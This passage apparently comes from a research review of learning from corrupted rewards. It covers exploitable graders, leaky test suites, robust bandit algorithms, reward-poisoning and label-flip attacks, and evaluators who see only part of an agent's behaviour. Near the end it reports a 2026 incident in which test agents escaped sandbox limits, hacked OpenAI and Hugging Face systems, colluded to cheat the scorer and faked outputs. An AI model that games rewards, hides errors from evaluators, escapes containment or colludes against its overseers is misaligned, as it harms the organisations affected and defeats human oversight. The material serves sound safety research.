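A grader that randomly accepted half of all wrong answers lowered Qwen's accuracy by 3 points, while the "python" grader, which made few errors at first, lowered it by 85. Egashira and colleagues also made a grader stricter by accepting near misses only above the right result, or only below it, which halved the range of wrong results it accepted. But accuracy ended lower than with the full range, especially for OLMo, probably because the grader now rewarded consistent over- or underestimates.

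Youden's index, J, would not have predicted the collapse in accuracy either. The "python" grader accepts every right answer, so its false-negative rate is zero and J, which then equals 1 minus the false-positive rate, can't be negative. Rad and colleagues' equation therefore predicts slow learning or none. The equation assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to be accepted, but this grader accepts every wrong answer with "python" and rejects all the others. Training can then favour "python" answers over honest attempts that sometimes fail.

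The effect also depends on the starting model and on how consistently the grader makes the error. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-1.5B never wrote "python" during training, so the same faulty grader did not harm it. When "python" triggered a false acceptance only half the time, the models did not learn to exploit the error.

These experiments used one arithmetic task and deliberately simple faults. The main patterns were the same for a 32-billion-parameter model and across three random seeds. Real judges can fail in a similar way. Gupta and Joshi describe a model trained against a judge that accepted stock openings. After training, 94 per cent of the model's outputs were just the words "Thought Process:". With another judge, 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

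### Test suites with gaps

Patterned errors also occur in the test suites that developers already use, because a weak suite accepts the same wrong program every time. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) measured how these errors affect training. Its main hypotheses and analyses were set before the data were collected. The study used MBPP, a set of short Python problems with about three tests each. An extended version, MBPP+, has about 105 different tests per problem.

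Zhang trained two copies of a model on the same 250 problems with the same settings, rewarding one with the original tests and the other with the extra tests. Zhang also used the extra tests to score both copies on 292 new problems. The main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, which Zhang trained in five pairs of 400-step runs. Zhang then repeated the experiment with deepseek-coder-1.3b and Llama-3.2-1B.

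For the main model, the original tests gave 8.4 points more reward during training, but the copy trained on them solved only 0.20 percentage points fewer of the new problems. The upper 95 per cent bound on this gap was 0.75 points, within the limit of 1.5 that Zhang had set in advance. But training added only about 2 points in total, so a loss of 0.75 would be around a third of the benefit.

The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests was 14.5 per cent in the first quarter of training and 15.2 per cent in the last, a difference too small to count as growth. The share was also flat for Llama and fell slightly for deepseek-coder. Zhang then ran both of these models for 800 steps and again found no growth. This is fairly strong evidence for deepseek-coder, but the Llama runs had a 63 per cent chance of missing a rise of about four percentage points.

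Some of the extra tests are faulty too, rejecting correct code or using inputs that the problem rules out, so a program that fails them may still be correct. Zhang therefore classified all 2,821 programs from the main model that failed the extra tests, using written rules checked by a person.

| Model | Share of these programs with real bugs |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 48% |
| deepseek-coder-1.3b | 45% |
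| Llama-3.2-1B | 63% |

The figure for Qwen has a wide interval, from 36 to 61 per cent, because a few problems account for many of the bugs. It also depends on the rules, falling from 69 to 60 to 48 per cent as Zhang recognised more faults in the extra tests. The Llama programs received the least thorough check. But the original tests clearly gave buggy code a substantial amount of reward, though this had little measurable effect on the models' ability.

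The bugs seem to have come from tendencies the models had before training. Zhang sampled programs from the models before training and kept those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. For 9 of the 11 most persistent faults, these programs already produced the typical wrong outputs. The models also did not converge on a particular exploit during training. On the largest of these faults, all 55 programs with confirmed bugs were different.

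GRPO's way of comparing answers helps explain this. If a right program and a wrong one both pass, they get the same reward, so the algorithm does not favour the wrong one. It can favour wrong programs when they are the only ones in a group that pass, which happened in 12 to 14 per cent of the groups with at least one passing program. The effect was apparently too weak or too scattered to make wrong programs more common.

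### When accepted errors spread

The "python" grader and the MBPP tests each accept the same wrong answers every time, so consistency alone does not make an error spread. Writing "python" probably spreads because a model that picks up the habit on one sum earns reward for it on all the others, whereas a gap in an MBPP test suite rewards a particular mistake on only one problem.

Moya and colleagues worked out when wrong answers that the grader accepts become more common, assuming a fixed grader that accepts every right answer. Let a be the share of answers the grader accepts and h the share of accepted answers that are wrong, so that accuracy is a(1 − h). If a rises from 50 to 60 per cent while h rises from 20 to 40 per cent, the observed reward rises but accuracy falls from 40 to 36 per cent.

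Whether h rises depends on how the model's parameters link different answers. Updates that favour right answers over rejected ones may favour accepted wrong answers even more, in which case h grows. They may instead favour right answers over accepted wrong ones, which can keep h down. Accepted wrong answers also push h up, more strongly as h rises, so errors that have begun to spread may spread faster. The condition describes only the next small update and can change during training.

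Fixed grading errors can still do harm. Gupta and Joshi report that wrong answer keys taken from a model's own mistakes lowered accuracy by 1.5 points when they made up 10 per cent of the keys and by 9.8 points when they made up all of them. This damage grew with the error rate, so developers could estimate it by checking a sample of the keys. If a model can learn to trigger the errors, developers also need to know which answers the grader wrongly accepts and how easily the model can produce them.

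Some of this can be measured in advance. Zhang took 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and, among those that passed the original tests, calculated how many failed the extra ones. The results predicted which problems would later reward such programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Repairing the 18 worst of the 250 test suites would remove about half of those rewards. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, degraded an exact grader in seven ways and still scored every answer with the original. They found that random noise only weakened learning, and that errors which preserved the ranking of answers did no harm. An audit of the grader, together with a short trial run to see how often the reward reached its maximum, predicted what kind of failure each full run would produce.

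Occasional access to a perfect grader also helps. When Egashira and colleagues used one on every tenth training step, most of the models that had levelled off too early kept improving. The "python" models needed one on every second step to avoid collapse. Even then, the models usually kept the rewarded habit but learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

An imperfect grader may still give one kind of verdict reliably. For example, a program that fails a valid test is certainly wrong, but one that passes may or may not be right. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) therefore trained models only by making rejected answers less likely, and gave accepted answers no reward. With imperfect graders for code, logic and mathematics, models trained this way were more likely to find a right answer within several attempts than models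 trained with the comparison methods. The approach depends on reliable rejections, so it would suit a test suite that has valid tests but misses some errors better than a mathematics checker that rejects 0.5 because the answer key has 1/2.

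## An adversary with a limited budget of false rewards

Faults in a sensor or a grader usually stay in place. Another large body of theory studies an adversary who may falsify any reward at any time, as long as the total corruption stays within a fixed *corruption budget* C. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) introduced this model for *bandits*, a simple kind of reinforcement learning problem. In each of T rounds, the learner chooses one of K options and sees only that option's reward. Its choices don't affect later rounds, so there is in effect a single state.

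One of their examples is click fraud. A website learns which advertisements people click on, and a competitor's bots repeatedly trigger an advertisement without clicking on it, so that it looks unpopular. The budget limits the sum, over all rounds, of the largest change to any option's reward:

Σₜ maxₐ |r̂ₜ(a) − ṙₜ(a)| ≤ C.

The adversary knows the probability of each choice but has to falsify the rewards before the learner makes its random draw.

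### Learners at several levels of caution

A standard bandit method tries the options in turn. After n tries of an option, it allows a margin of error of √(L/n) on either side of that option's average reward, where L = log(2KT/δ) and δ is the accepted probability of failure. It permanently drops any option whose range falls entirely below another's.

Suppose two options have average rewards of 0.9 and 0.5, T is a million and δ is 0.01, so L is about 20. An adversary who reports 0 for the better option and 1 for the worse one can make the learner drop the better one after only 80 tries of each. At most 160 units of false reward therefore make the learner lose an average of 0.4 per round for the rest of the run, or about 400,000 in total.

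If the learner knows C, it can widen each margin by C/n, the most the adversary can shift an average. In the example, the learner drops the worse option after at most about 10,500 tries and loses about 4,200. But the wider margins increase its loss even when nobody falsifies any rewards.

Lykouris and colleagues removed both drawbacks by running about log T learners side by side. In each round, the algorithm picks learner number ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ). Learner 8 plays one round in 256, so a budget of 160 reaches it as only about 0.6 units on average, and its data are nearly clean. It is slow, but when it drops an option, all the faster learners have to drop it too. The fast learners therefore do most of the work, and the slow ones correct their mistakes. Let Δₐ be the difference in average reward between the best option and option a. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most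 of order

Σₐ (K·C·log(KT/δ) + log T) · log(KT/δ) / Δₐ,

where the sum leaves out the best option. This result doesn't require the learner to know C. It holds whether regret counts observed or true rewards, since the two totals differ by at most C.

Some loss proportional to C is unavoidable. If one option gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, an adversary can make them look identical for C rounds, and the learner can do no better than guess, losing C/2 on average.

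The bound above multiplies C by 1/Δₐ, so it becomes large when options have similar average rewards. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) separates the two effects. Its algorithm never permanently drops an option. It works in increasingly long phases, tries options that look poor a few times in each, and estimates rewards only from the previous phase, so early false rewards soon lose their influence. Ignoring logarithms, its regret is at most of order √(KT) + KC. With K = 10 options and T = 1,000,000 rounds, the first term is about 3,200, so a corruption budget of C = 316 only doubles the bound.

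### From bandits to sequential decisions

*Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) extended the idea to MDPs in which the agent starts again after every H steps. Here C is the number of corrupted episodes, and the adversary may falsify both the rewards and the transitions in them. The adversary sees the agent's randomised policy before deciding whether to corrupt an episode.

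Running several learners is harder in this setting, because a cautious learner may never visit the states where a fast one makes its mistakes. The algorithm therefore sometimes switches from a fast learner to a more cautious one in the middle of an episode. The cautious learners also pass down lists of actions that could still be optimal, and the faster ones choose from those lists. For finite sets of states and actions, the regret over T steps is at most of order

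C·√(|S||A|T) + |S|²|A|C + |S||A|C²,

ignoring logarithms and powers of H.

This bound multiplies C by √T, so it becomes useless once C reaches about √T. Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, reduced it to order √T + C, where T now counts episodes, again without knowing C. They run several learners, each designed for a different budget, and compare their results to detect which of the assumed budgets are too low. The adversary bases each round's corruption on what happened in earlier rounds. For environments with too many states to list, where rewards and transitions are linear in known features, they achieve the same rate only with an algorithm that is too slow to run in practice.

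The table compares the two rates for a million episodes, each with a total reward between 0 and 1. It leaves out constants and the numbers of states and actions.

| Budget C | (1 + C)√T + C² | √T + C | Second bound, per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11,100 | 1,010 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 111,000 | 1,100 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | No guarantee | 2,000 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 | No guarantee | 101,000 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | No guarantee | No guarantee | – |

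### Why one corrupt state exhausts the budget

The last row is the case of the robot in the shower, where the sensor overstates the reward by 1. A robot that stays for T steps receives T units of false reward, so the bound is √T + T, which is more than any agent could lose. Wei and colleagues count the worst false reward anywhere in the environment in each round, so the shower would use up the budget even if the robot never went in.

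Counting only the false rewards the robot receives doesn't help either. If it visits the shower n times, the bound becomes √T + n, which allows a loss of 1 per visit. A robot that stays in the shower forever loses only 0.8 per step compared with the kitchen, so it satisfies the bound.

Now suppose the sensor dries out after 1,000 of a million steps. The budget is then 1,000, or √T, and a robust learner's total loss is of order 2,000, or 0.002 per step. Even a robot that averages its readings would recover. After 1,000 readings of 1 in the shower, another 250 readings of 0 bring the average down to 0.8, equal to the kitchen's.

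Falsely low readings are more dangerous under a small budget. If the kitchen reads 0 on the robot's first few visits, a robot that chooses whichever option has the highest average reading may never go back to collect the correct readings. The robust algorithms guard against this by continuing to try options that look poor.

A small budget also rules out the reversed twin from the No Free Lunch theorem, since nearly every reading in that world is false. Unlike a limit on the number of corrupt states, a budget allows false readings in every state, including the laboratory, provided they are few or small enough in total.

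### Adversaries who see the choice first

The method of rarely running cautious learners works because the adversary can't tell which learner will play next. A *strong* adversary sees the learner's choice before falsifying the reward. This breaks many algorithms for problems where the true rewards also change over time. These algorithms divide each observed reward by the probability of the choice, so the reward from a choice with a probability of 1 per cent is multiplied by 100. The adversary can wait for those rounds and shift the estimate by 100 with one unit of false reward.

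*Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) solves this problem for bandits where each of K options has d features and the reward is linear in those features. The algorithm limits the weight of rare choices in its estimates, and its regret is at most of order √(dT·log K) + dC, ignoring other logarithmic factors. No algorithm can improve on the dC term by more than a logarithmic factor. The learner has to know C. Whether an efficient algorithm can achieve the same rate for very large sets of options is still an open problem.

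Not knowing C can make the best possible regret guarantee worse. *Decoupling Corruption and Horizon in Robust Contextual Pricing* (2026) considers a seller who sets a price in each round. If the seller doesn't know C, no algorithm can guarantee regret of order C + log T with probability 1 − 1/T for every budget, even if the adversary must plan the whole attack in advance.

### When an attacker can take control

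In *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026), an attacker wants the agent to follow a particular *target policy*, and every change it makes to the agent's rewards counts against its budget. An environment is attackable if, for any learner whose regret per episode shrinks to zero, the attacker can make the learner follow the target policy in nearly all episodes with a budget that grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

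The analysis covers linear MDPs, where rewards and transitions are linear in known features. The attacker considers only false reward functions that are also linear in the features, have bounded parameters and leave the reward of every target action unchanged. Among these, the attacker chooses the one that makes the target action better than every alternative by the largest margin, ε*, in all states that the target policy visits. A standard optimisation program can compute ε*, and the environment is attackable exactly when ε* is above zero.

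The attack requires few false rewards because the attacker corrupts the reward only when the agent deviates from the target policy. The agent deviates less and less often once the target policy looks best to it.

Suppose three options have true rewards of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5, and the features force the third reward to be the average of the other two. An attacker who wants the first option can lower the second reward to 0, which lowers the third to 0.1, so the first looks best at 0.2. If the attacker wants the third option instead, they have to leave its reward at 0.5. One of the other two must then be at least 0.5, so the third can never look strictly best. Resistance to attack therefore depends on the features and the target policy as well as the learner.

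This doesn't contradict the bounds for robust learners, because the amount of corruption an attack needs depends on the learner. If a linear bandit learner can withstand a corruption budget of C with little regret, an attacker needs a budget larger than C to make it choose badly in nearly every round.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tested the criterion on three simulated control tasks, using linear approximations that a neural network had learned. Each training run produced a different approximation, some attackable and others resistant. They collected 100 of each kind and ran attacks for up to 20,000 episodes.

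| Task | Target behaviour | Attack succeeded, "attackable" | Attack failed, "resistant" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | Run backwards | 100% | 91% |
| MountainCar | Climb the opposite hill | 98% | 88% |
| Pendulum | Hold the pole at 90 degrees | 97% | 93% |

The criterion predicted most outcomes, but about one in ten attacks on "resistant" environments succeeded. The classification is also specific to the learned approximation of a task. The same task could be attackable in one approximation and resistant in another, so a "resistant" classification doesn't certify that the original task is safe.

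### Flipped human preferences

When the feedback consists of comparisons between two answers, an adversary can flip the label that records which one a person preferred. Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, let a strong adversary flip up to C labels. The true reward is linear in d features, and a known function turns the difference between two rewards into the probability of preferring one answer. Let κ be the smallest slope of that function. The regret is at most of order

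(d·√T + d·C)/κ.

The method gives less weight to a comparison when the learner has little data on the features in which the two answers differ. A single flipped label can dominate the estimate in that case, but it has little effect among hundreds of similar comparisons.

The damage grows if the agent has to avoid rare disasters. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, judge an agent by its average reward in the worst fraction α of outcomes. With known transitions and a known upper bound on C, their regret bound over T episodes is of order

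(d/κ)·√(T/α) + d·C/(κα).

For α = 0.05, the ordinary regret from learning rises by a factor of about 4.5, but the regret from false labels rises by a factor of 20, because all of the false labels may affect the worst outcomes.

Developers often train on a fixed set of comparisons instead. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studies *direct preference optimisation*, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. For a simplified model whose log-probabilities are linear in fixed features, flipping a label shifts the training gradient by an amount that depends only on the two answers. The defender can therefore calculate how much harm each flip could do without knowing which labels are false. The paper's method discards the C comparisons with the largest possible effect.

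Suppose an adversary flips 100 of 10,000 comparisons, and a flip can shift the gradient of its own comparison by 1 for the 100 most influential comparisons and by at most 0.5 for the others. Without any defence, the flips shift the average gradient by at most 0.01. Trimming those 100 comparisons lowers this limit to 0.005, but losing them may itself shift the average by up to 0.015. In general, the guarantee for trimming is never better than the simple limit for undefended training, so the theorem doesn't prove that trimming helps. In the experiments, trimming helped most when the flips were concentrated on the most influential comparisons.

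In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) measured how much false labels harm reward models in practice by flipping random labels in a public set of human preferences and training two reward models on the result. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers halved at 16 per cent false labels in the model with 86 million parameters, and at 33 per cent in the model with 2 billion. With hundreds of features, the worst-case bounds would guarantee nothing at such rates.

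Much of the damage would not have shown up in the usual check, accuracy on comparisons, which fell by only 0.9 percentage points when 10 per cent of labels were flipped. With half the labels flipped, best-of-64 sampling was no better than picking at random, although the scores kept rising as the number of candidates grew.

The number of false labels also predicted the harm poorly. When Wu flipped the labels on the 30 per cent of comparisons with the closest scores, the smaller model reversed 40 per cent of its preferences, nearly as many as when half of all labels were flipped at random (44 per cent). Flipping the 30 per cent with the clearest winners reversed only 23 per cent. Trimming by possible influence may not protect the close comparisons, since two answers can have very different features and still be almost equally good.

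People may not notice such flips. Wu asked 50 participants to choose between two answers and explain their choice. In 200 trials, Wu presented the rejected answer as the chosen one. Participants failed to notice in 91 per cent of those trials, and many justified a choice they had not made.

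## What the cases assume and how well the assumptions fit real systems

The ten cases differ in what they assume about false rewards and in what else the agent has to go on.

| Case | Assumption about false rewards | Extra information | Guarantee or result | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any agent, no limits | None | None | Every agent risks at least half the largest possible regret | Any assumption that excludes the reversed twins |
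| Bayesian agents | At most q corrupt states | A prior, safe states | Can still lose 1 − 1/n per step | Two false readings are enough |
| Cross-checking | At most q corrupt states | Reports from a safe state or from more than 2q states | Regret per step shrinks to zero | Errors that every source shares |
| Decoupled approval | Each state adds the same amount to every answer | Approval of actions not taken | Tampering in 6% of episodes, against 78% for a standard learner | Actions that raise only their own approval |
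| Panels of judges, verified records | Judges err mostly independently | Several verdicts, or some verified answers | Nine judges equal about two independent votes | Shared errors, or wrong conclusions from a record |
| Quantilising agent | At most q corrupt states, many good ones | The value of q, to set the threshold | Loss per step of at most 1 − (1 − √(q/\|S\|))² | More corrupt states than good ones on the list |
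| Spike detection | True rewards are smooth, false ones stand out | A distance between states | Full true reward on two small grids | Smooth errors, genuine spikes |
| Surrogate rewards | Random flips at fixed rates | The flip rates, known or estimated | Q-learning converges to the correct values | Errors that follow a pattern |
| Automatic graders | Random errors, with J above zero | None | Accuracy rises, but more slowly | False acceptances that a model can learn to trigger |
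| Robust learners | Total false reward of at most C | Sometimes C | Regret of order √T + C | A state that stays corrupt |

Every positive result assumes a known link between observed and true reward. With decoupled approval, or with random flips and a positive J, the better of two options still looks better on average, so the agent doesn't need to know which readings are false. Cross-checking and spike detection let the agent find the false readings. Quantilising agents and robust learners can't identify them but limit the harm from them. The Bayesian agents fail because the link they rely on, limited corruption, is too weak. It excludes the reversed twin but leaves other worlds that the agents can't tell apart.

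Designers have to specify how the observed reward relates to the true reward, because reward data alone can't confirm that relationship. Whether a result applies to a real system therefore depends on how closely the system fits the 2017 model's assumptions.

### An agent that always knows its state

In the 2017 model, the agent always knows which state it is in. This assumption holds on a grid and for a language model answering a single question, where the state is the text so far, but it often fails for a robot with a camera. Everitt and colleagues end their paper with seven open questions, including what happens if the state is hidden or the signal that identifies it is corrupt.

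Even cross-checking could fail if the state signal is corrupt. Suppose steam in the shower makes the robot's camera show the hall on some visits and the kitchen on others. The robot then records the shower's false reports under three places. If it collects one report per place, as the proof allows, all three reports can come from the shower.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the agent sees everything that happens but the human evaluator sees only part of it.

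### Corruption that the agent cannot change

The corruption function always gives the same reading in the same state. That is reasonable for a wiring fault or a wrong answer key, but not for an agent that can rewire its sensor or influence its supervisor. The model can include such an agent if the state describes the condition of the reward channel, but this makes the other assumptions harder to satisfy. If the 25-tile grid had a reward channel with ten switches, it would have 25 · 2¹⁰ = 25,600 states. If the channel worked only with every switch in its original position, all but 25 of those states might be corrupt, and neither a majority vote nor a random choice would then help.

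Everitt and colleagues also leave open the case where corruption changes over time or the agent can influence it. Decoupled approval partly addresses this case because it allows an action to tamper with the next answer, as long as the action shifts every possible answer equally. Robust learners tolerate any change in the corruption within a fixed budget.

Both answers concern what happens during learning. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* also raises the question of whether an agent trained with good checks that prevented tampering could still have an incentive to tamper after training. That depends on how the agent generalises to situations without those checks, which the paper's theorems don't cover.

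Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that if an agent can seize its reward mechanism and protect itself afterwards, doing so is the optimal way to maximise reward. They base this on *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. The argument applies to agents that plan for future reward, not to those trained on myopic approval.

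### Few enough states to visit

The 2017 theorems assume the agent can visit every state. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ different 100-word answers, so a language model has to generalise from a tiny fraction of them. Generalising can spread errors, as it did for the models that learned to write "python", but it can also help correct them, as in the distributional reward critic.

Everitt and colleagues asked which observation graphs would let an agent learn the true reward if there were infinitely many states, and none of the ten cases resolves this. They also asked for versions of the quantilising agent that work with infinitely many states and that are efficient enough to use. Best-of-n sampling partly meets both needs because it doesn't require a list of every possible answer. But it picks the highest-scoring answer in the sample, so it lacks the 2017 quantilising agent's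 guarantee about true reward.

### A known limit on corrupt states

Engineers can sometimes justify a limit on the number of corrupt states, for example if each sensor covers one place and sensors rarely fail. But a mistake in a rule can affect any number of states. The "python" grader had a single fault, which corrupted the reward for every wrong answer containing that word. Designers who base q on the number of bugs they expect may therefore set it far too low.

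Spike detection and the best robust learners don't need a limit specified in advance, though both can fail when false readings are too common.

Two of the 2017 questions concern agents with only rough information about corruption. The first is when a quantilising agent could adjust its own threshold. The second is whether quantilising gives a better guarantee when cross-checks almost meet the condition for learning the true reward. A rough calculation suggests that it could. Suppose 10 of 1,000 states are corrupt and cross-checks expose nine of them. If high rewards are just as common among the remaining states, excluding those nine lowers the largest possible loss from 0.19 to about 0.06 per step.

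### Safe states and evaluators who see only part

In a safe state, every report is correct or blank. A well-tested laboratory sensor may come close to this. Human evaluators can meet this standard only if they know what the agent did, but they often see only a log or a final answer. For robots that learn from human actions, Everitt and colleagues asked for a direct condition, comparable to having more than 2q sources, under which the robot's misperceptions would do no harm.

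Lang and colleagues studied what an agent learns from evaluators who see only part of its behaviour. In one of their examples, an agent installs software and can hide error messages from the log that the evaluator reads. Suppose an installation succeeds 60 per cent of the time. Success is worth 1, a visible failure −1, a hidden failure −2 and doing nothing 0. The log is empty both after a hidden failure and when the agent does nothing. An evaluator who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that an empty log conceals a failure rates an empty log −0.2.

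| What the agent does | Average rating | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.2 | 0 |
| Installs, shows errors | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Installs, hides errors | 0.52 | −0.2 |

Training on these ratings teaches the agent to hide errors, and would stop doing so only if the evaluator put the chance of a concealed failure above 50 per cent.

Too much suspicion can also do harm. In a second example, the log is empty if an installation succeeded or if the agent skipped it. If the evaluator usually suspects skipping, the agent learns to produce long logs to prove that it succeeded, even though the evaluator would rather not read them.

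Lang and colleagues proved that at least one of these two faults must occur whenever such training picks the wrong policy, provided that the same events always produce the same observations. Let Ġ be the true total reward of an episode and Ĝ the total that the evaluator infers from what is visible. An episode's overestimation is the amount by which Ĝ exceeds Ġ, and its underestimation is the amount by which Ĝ falls short. Averaged over a policy's episodes,

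Ĝ − Ġ = overestimation − underestimation.

If neither the policy with the highest average Ĝ nor the truly best policy is best by the other's standard, the first has a higher Ĝ and a lower Ġ than the second. The left side is therefore larger for the first policy, so it must have more overestimation, less underestimation or both. Lang and colleagues call the increase in overestimation *deceptive inflation* and the decrease in underestimation *overjustification*. Neither term implies that the agent has intentions.

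An obvious remedy is to model what the evaluator believes and interpret the ratings accordingly. In tests with a simulated evaluator whose beliefs were known exactly, this produced the best policy in three of four settings where ordinary training had failed. Lang and colleagues attributed one of the three successes to luck, because the ratings in that setting did not determine the true reward. In the first example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent had turned off error messages, so the ratings determine only an average value for the two cases. A reward function that assigns a much higher value to turning the messages off fits the ratings equally well. Where the ratings do determine the true totals, small mistakes about the evaluator's beliefs cause only small errors.

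Specifying someone's beliefs about every possible sequence of events is unrealistic, so Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, model beliefs about a smaller number of features. They discuss a simulated robot hand that evaluators thought was grasping a ball when it was only in front of it. Let εᵢ be how strongly the evaluator believes feature i is present, and wᵢ how much the evaluator values it. The rating is then

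Ĝ = Σ εᵢ · wᵢ.

If the evaluator is sure the hand is grasping the ball and gives a rating of 1, a learner that knows this belief attributes the rating to grasping, so the hand earns nothing for hovering. This recovers the true values if evaluators' beliefs cover the combinations of features that can actually occur. If evaluators never notice hovering, for example, the learner can't infer from their ratings what they think of it. Lang and Forré suggest using large AI models to build the belief models, but have not tested this.

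Extra evaluators don't help if they all read the same log. Lang and colleagues mention combining evaluations that take few resources with a few that take more but let the evaluator see everything. The latter would serve as safe states if the evaluator also understood what they saw.

### Rewards that are sometimes missing

An agent may also receive no reading, for instance when the supervisor is away. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) study environments where a monitor either shows the agent the true reward or hides it. In the cross-checking theorem's terms, every state is safe but some reports are missing.

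The agent can influence what it sees. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) describes an agent that can collect a small coin or a large one, but sees their rewards only after pressing a button that turns on monitoring, which reduces its total reward. An agent that assumes the best about unseen rewards values both coins equally and takes the small one because it is closer. It has to turn on the monitoring, despite the lost reward, to learn that the large coin is better.

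Kazemipour and colleagues' algorithm encourages the agent to explore by adding a bonus to each uncertain reward. The bonus shrinks in proportion to 1/√N after N observations, so a reward that the agent can never observe would keep its full bonus for ever. The algorithm therefore assumes the lowest possible value for any reward it has not yet seen, and has separate phases in which the agent looks for missing readings. Kazemipour and colleagues proved that the agent learns the best policy under this worst-case assumption in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The algorithm also learned faster than an earlier one in more than 48 test environments.

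A blank is less dangerous than a false reading because the agent can detect that information is missing. If the house robot's designers distrust the sensor in the shower, they can disconnect it. A cautious robot then treats the shower as worth 0 and stays in the kitchen. It loses 0.2 per step if the shower is really worth 1, but it would lose 0.8 by trusting a false 1. However, the designers have to know which sensor to distrust. Kazemipour and colleagues assume the monitor never shows a false reward, which rules out the shower sensor's original fault.

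Some gaps in the observed rewards are too large for any method to overcome. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls an environment hopeless if every policy is optimal for some reward function that the agent can't rule out, as when the agent never observes any rewards. An agent that never observes rewards is therefore about as badly off as one whose rewards can be corrupted without restriction.

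### A single true reward

The definition of regret assumes that there is one true reward function. This is reasonable for chess or arithmetic, but people disagree about what a household robot should do. Suppose one resident gives the kitchen a value of 1 and the shower 0, and another has the opposite preferences. A robot that divides its time equally loses half a unit per step by either resident's standard. The two-state agent that can't tell whether its sensor is reversed has the same loss. Here, though, more information wouldn't help, because both residents are reporting their preferences correctly, so the designers have to decide how much weight to give each one.

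Lang and colleagues also assume a single evaluator with fixed preferences. They justify this by pointing to cases where a written standard for the AI's behaviour guides the evaluators' choices. Some of the work they cite relaxes the assumption. Chidambaram and colleagues and Park and colleagues study evaluators with different preferences, and Kausik and colleagues study an evaluator whose choices depend on a changing internal state, such as a mood. Lang and Forré drop the assumption that the value of an episode is the sum of the rewards for its individual steps, so their method can represent a person who cares about how events unfold as a whole.

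### Cases from 2025 and 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around both restrictions and broke into the research systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI says a main cause was the agents' attempts to cheat on the test. By 19 July, agents had gained full administrator access to a research cluster that supported OpenAI's virtual machines.

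An agent with that much control over the computers around it may also be able to alter its own reward channel, so designers can't assume that the corruption function is fixed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents could also read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring. Designers can't treat a system as a safe state if the agent can take control of it.

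The test was also far from an easy environment, meaning one where high true rewards are common. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks before the incident, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board were among those 198. If an agent can't find an honest solution, cheating may be the only way to get a high observed reward. A quantilising agent would not be safe either, because every high-scoring option on its list might be a cheat.

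An agent in the 2017 model learns about rewards only from its readings, but some of these agents had also read the test's published paper and code. They inferred that the grader would check how they had found each answer, so many that already had the right answer kept attacking Hugging Face for days. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, and the extra effort did not improve their scores. They were acting on a reward they had predicted, which was neither the true reward nor the observed one, so the reward they received does not explain what they did.

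*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research. During one week, about 1,200 agents used the message board to help one another cheat, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their most common reason was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick or alter it. Agents also tried to replace the programs they had to exploit with easier versions. Altering either the scorer or the programs would have changed how the observed reward related to the true one. Some agents ended their own runs to gather information about the scorer for the others. The 2017 model has only one agent, so it can't represent a group in which some members give up their own reward to help the rest find faults.

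Evaluators could not fully rely on the record of events either. More than 7 per cent of the transcripts contained outputs that agents had faked, although those the investigators saw were easy to recognise as tests. The investigators found no successful changes to the original transcripts, and agents seldom appeared to be trying to deceive people. The inquiry was independent and unpaid, but its agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, and nearly all its data came from that one week.

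Another case in OpenAI's account is closer to the original model. During training, an agent assigned to recreate a software package exploited a flaw in the testing interface, copied the original package and received a high reward. Like the robot in the shower, it had found a state with a false reading, and ordinary learning then made the behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the test system became more common during one training run that contributed to the main model in the July incident. It says that rewarding these attempts may have made the model more likely to use similar methods later. If so, a false reward in training can cause harm in situations where the agent receives no reward, and a regret bound for the training period doesn't measure that harm.

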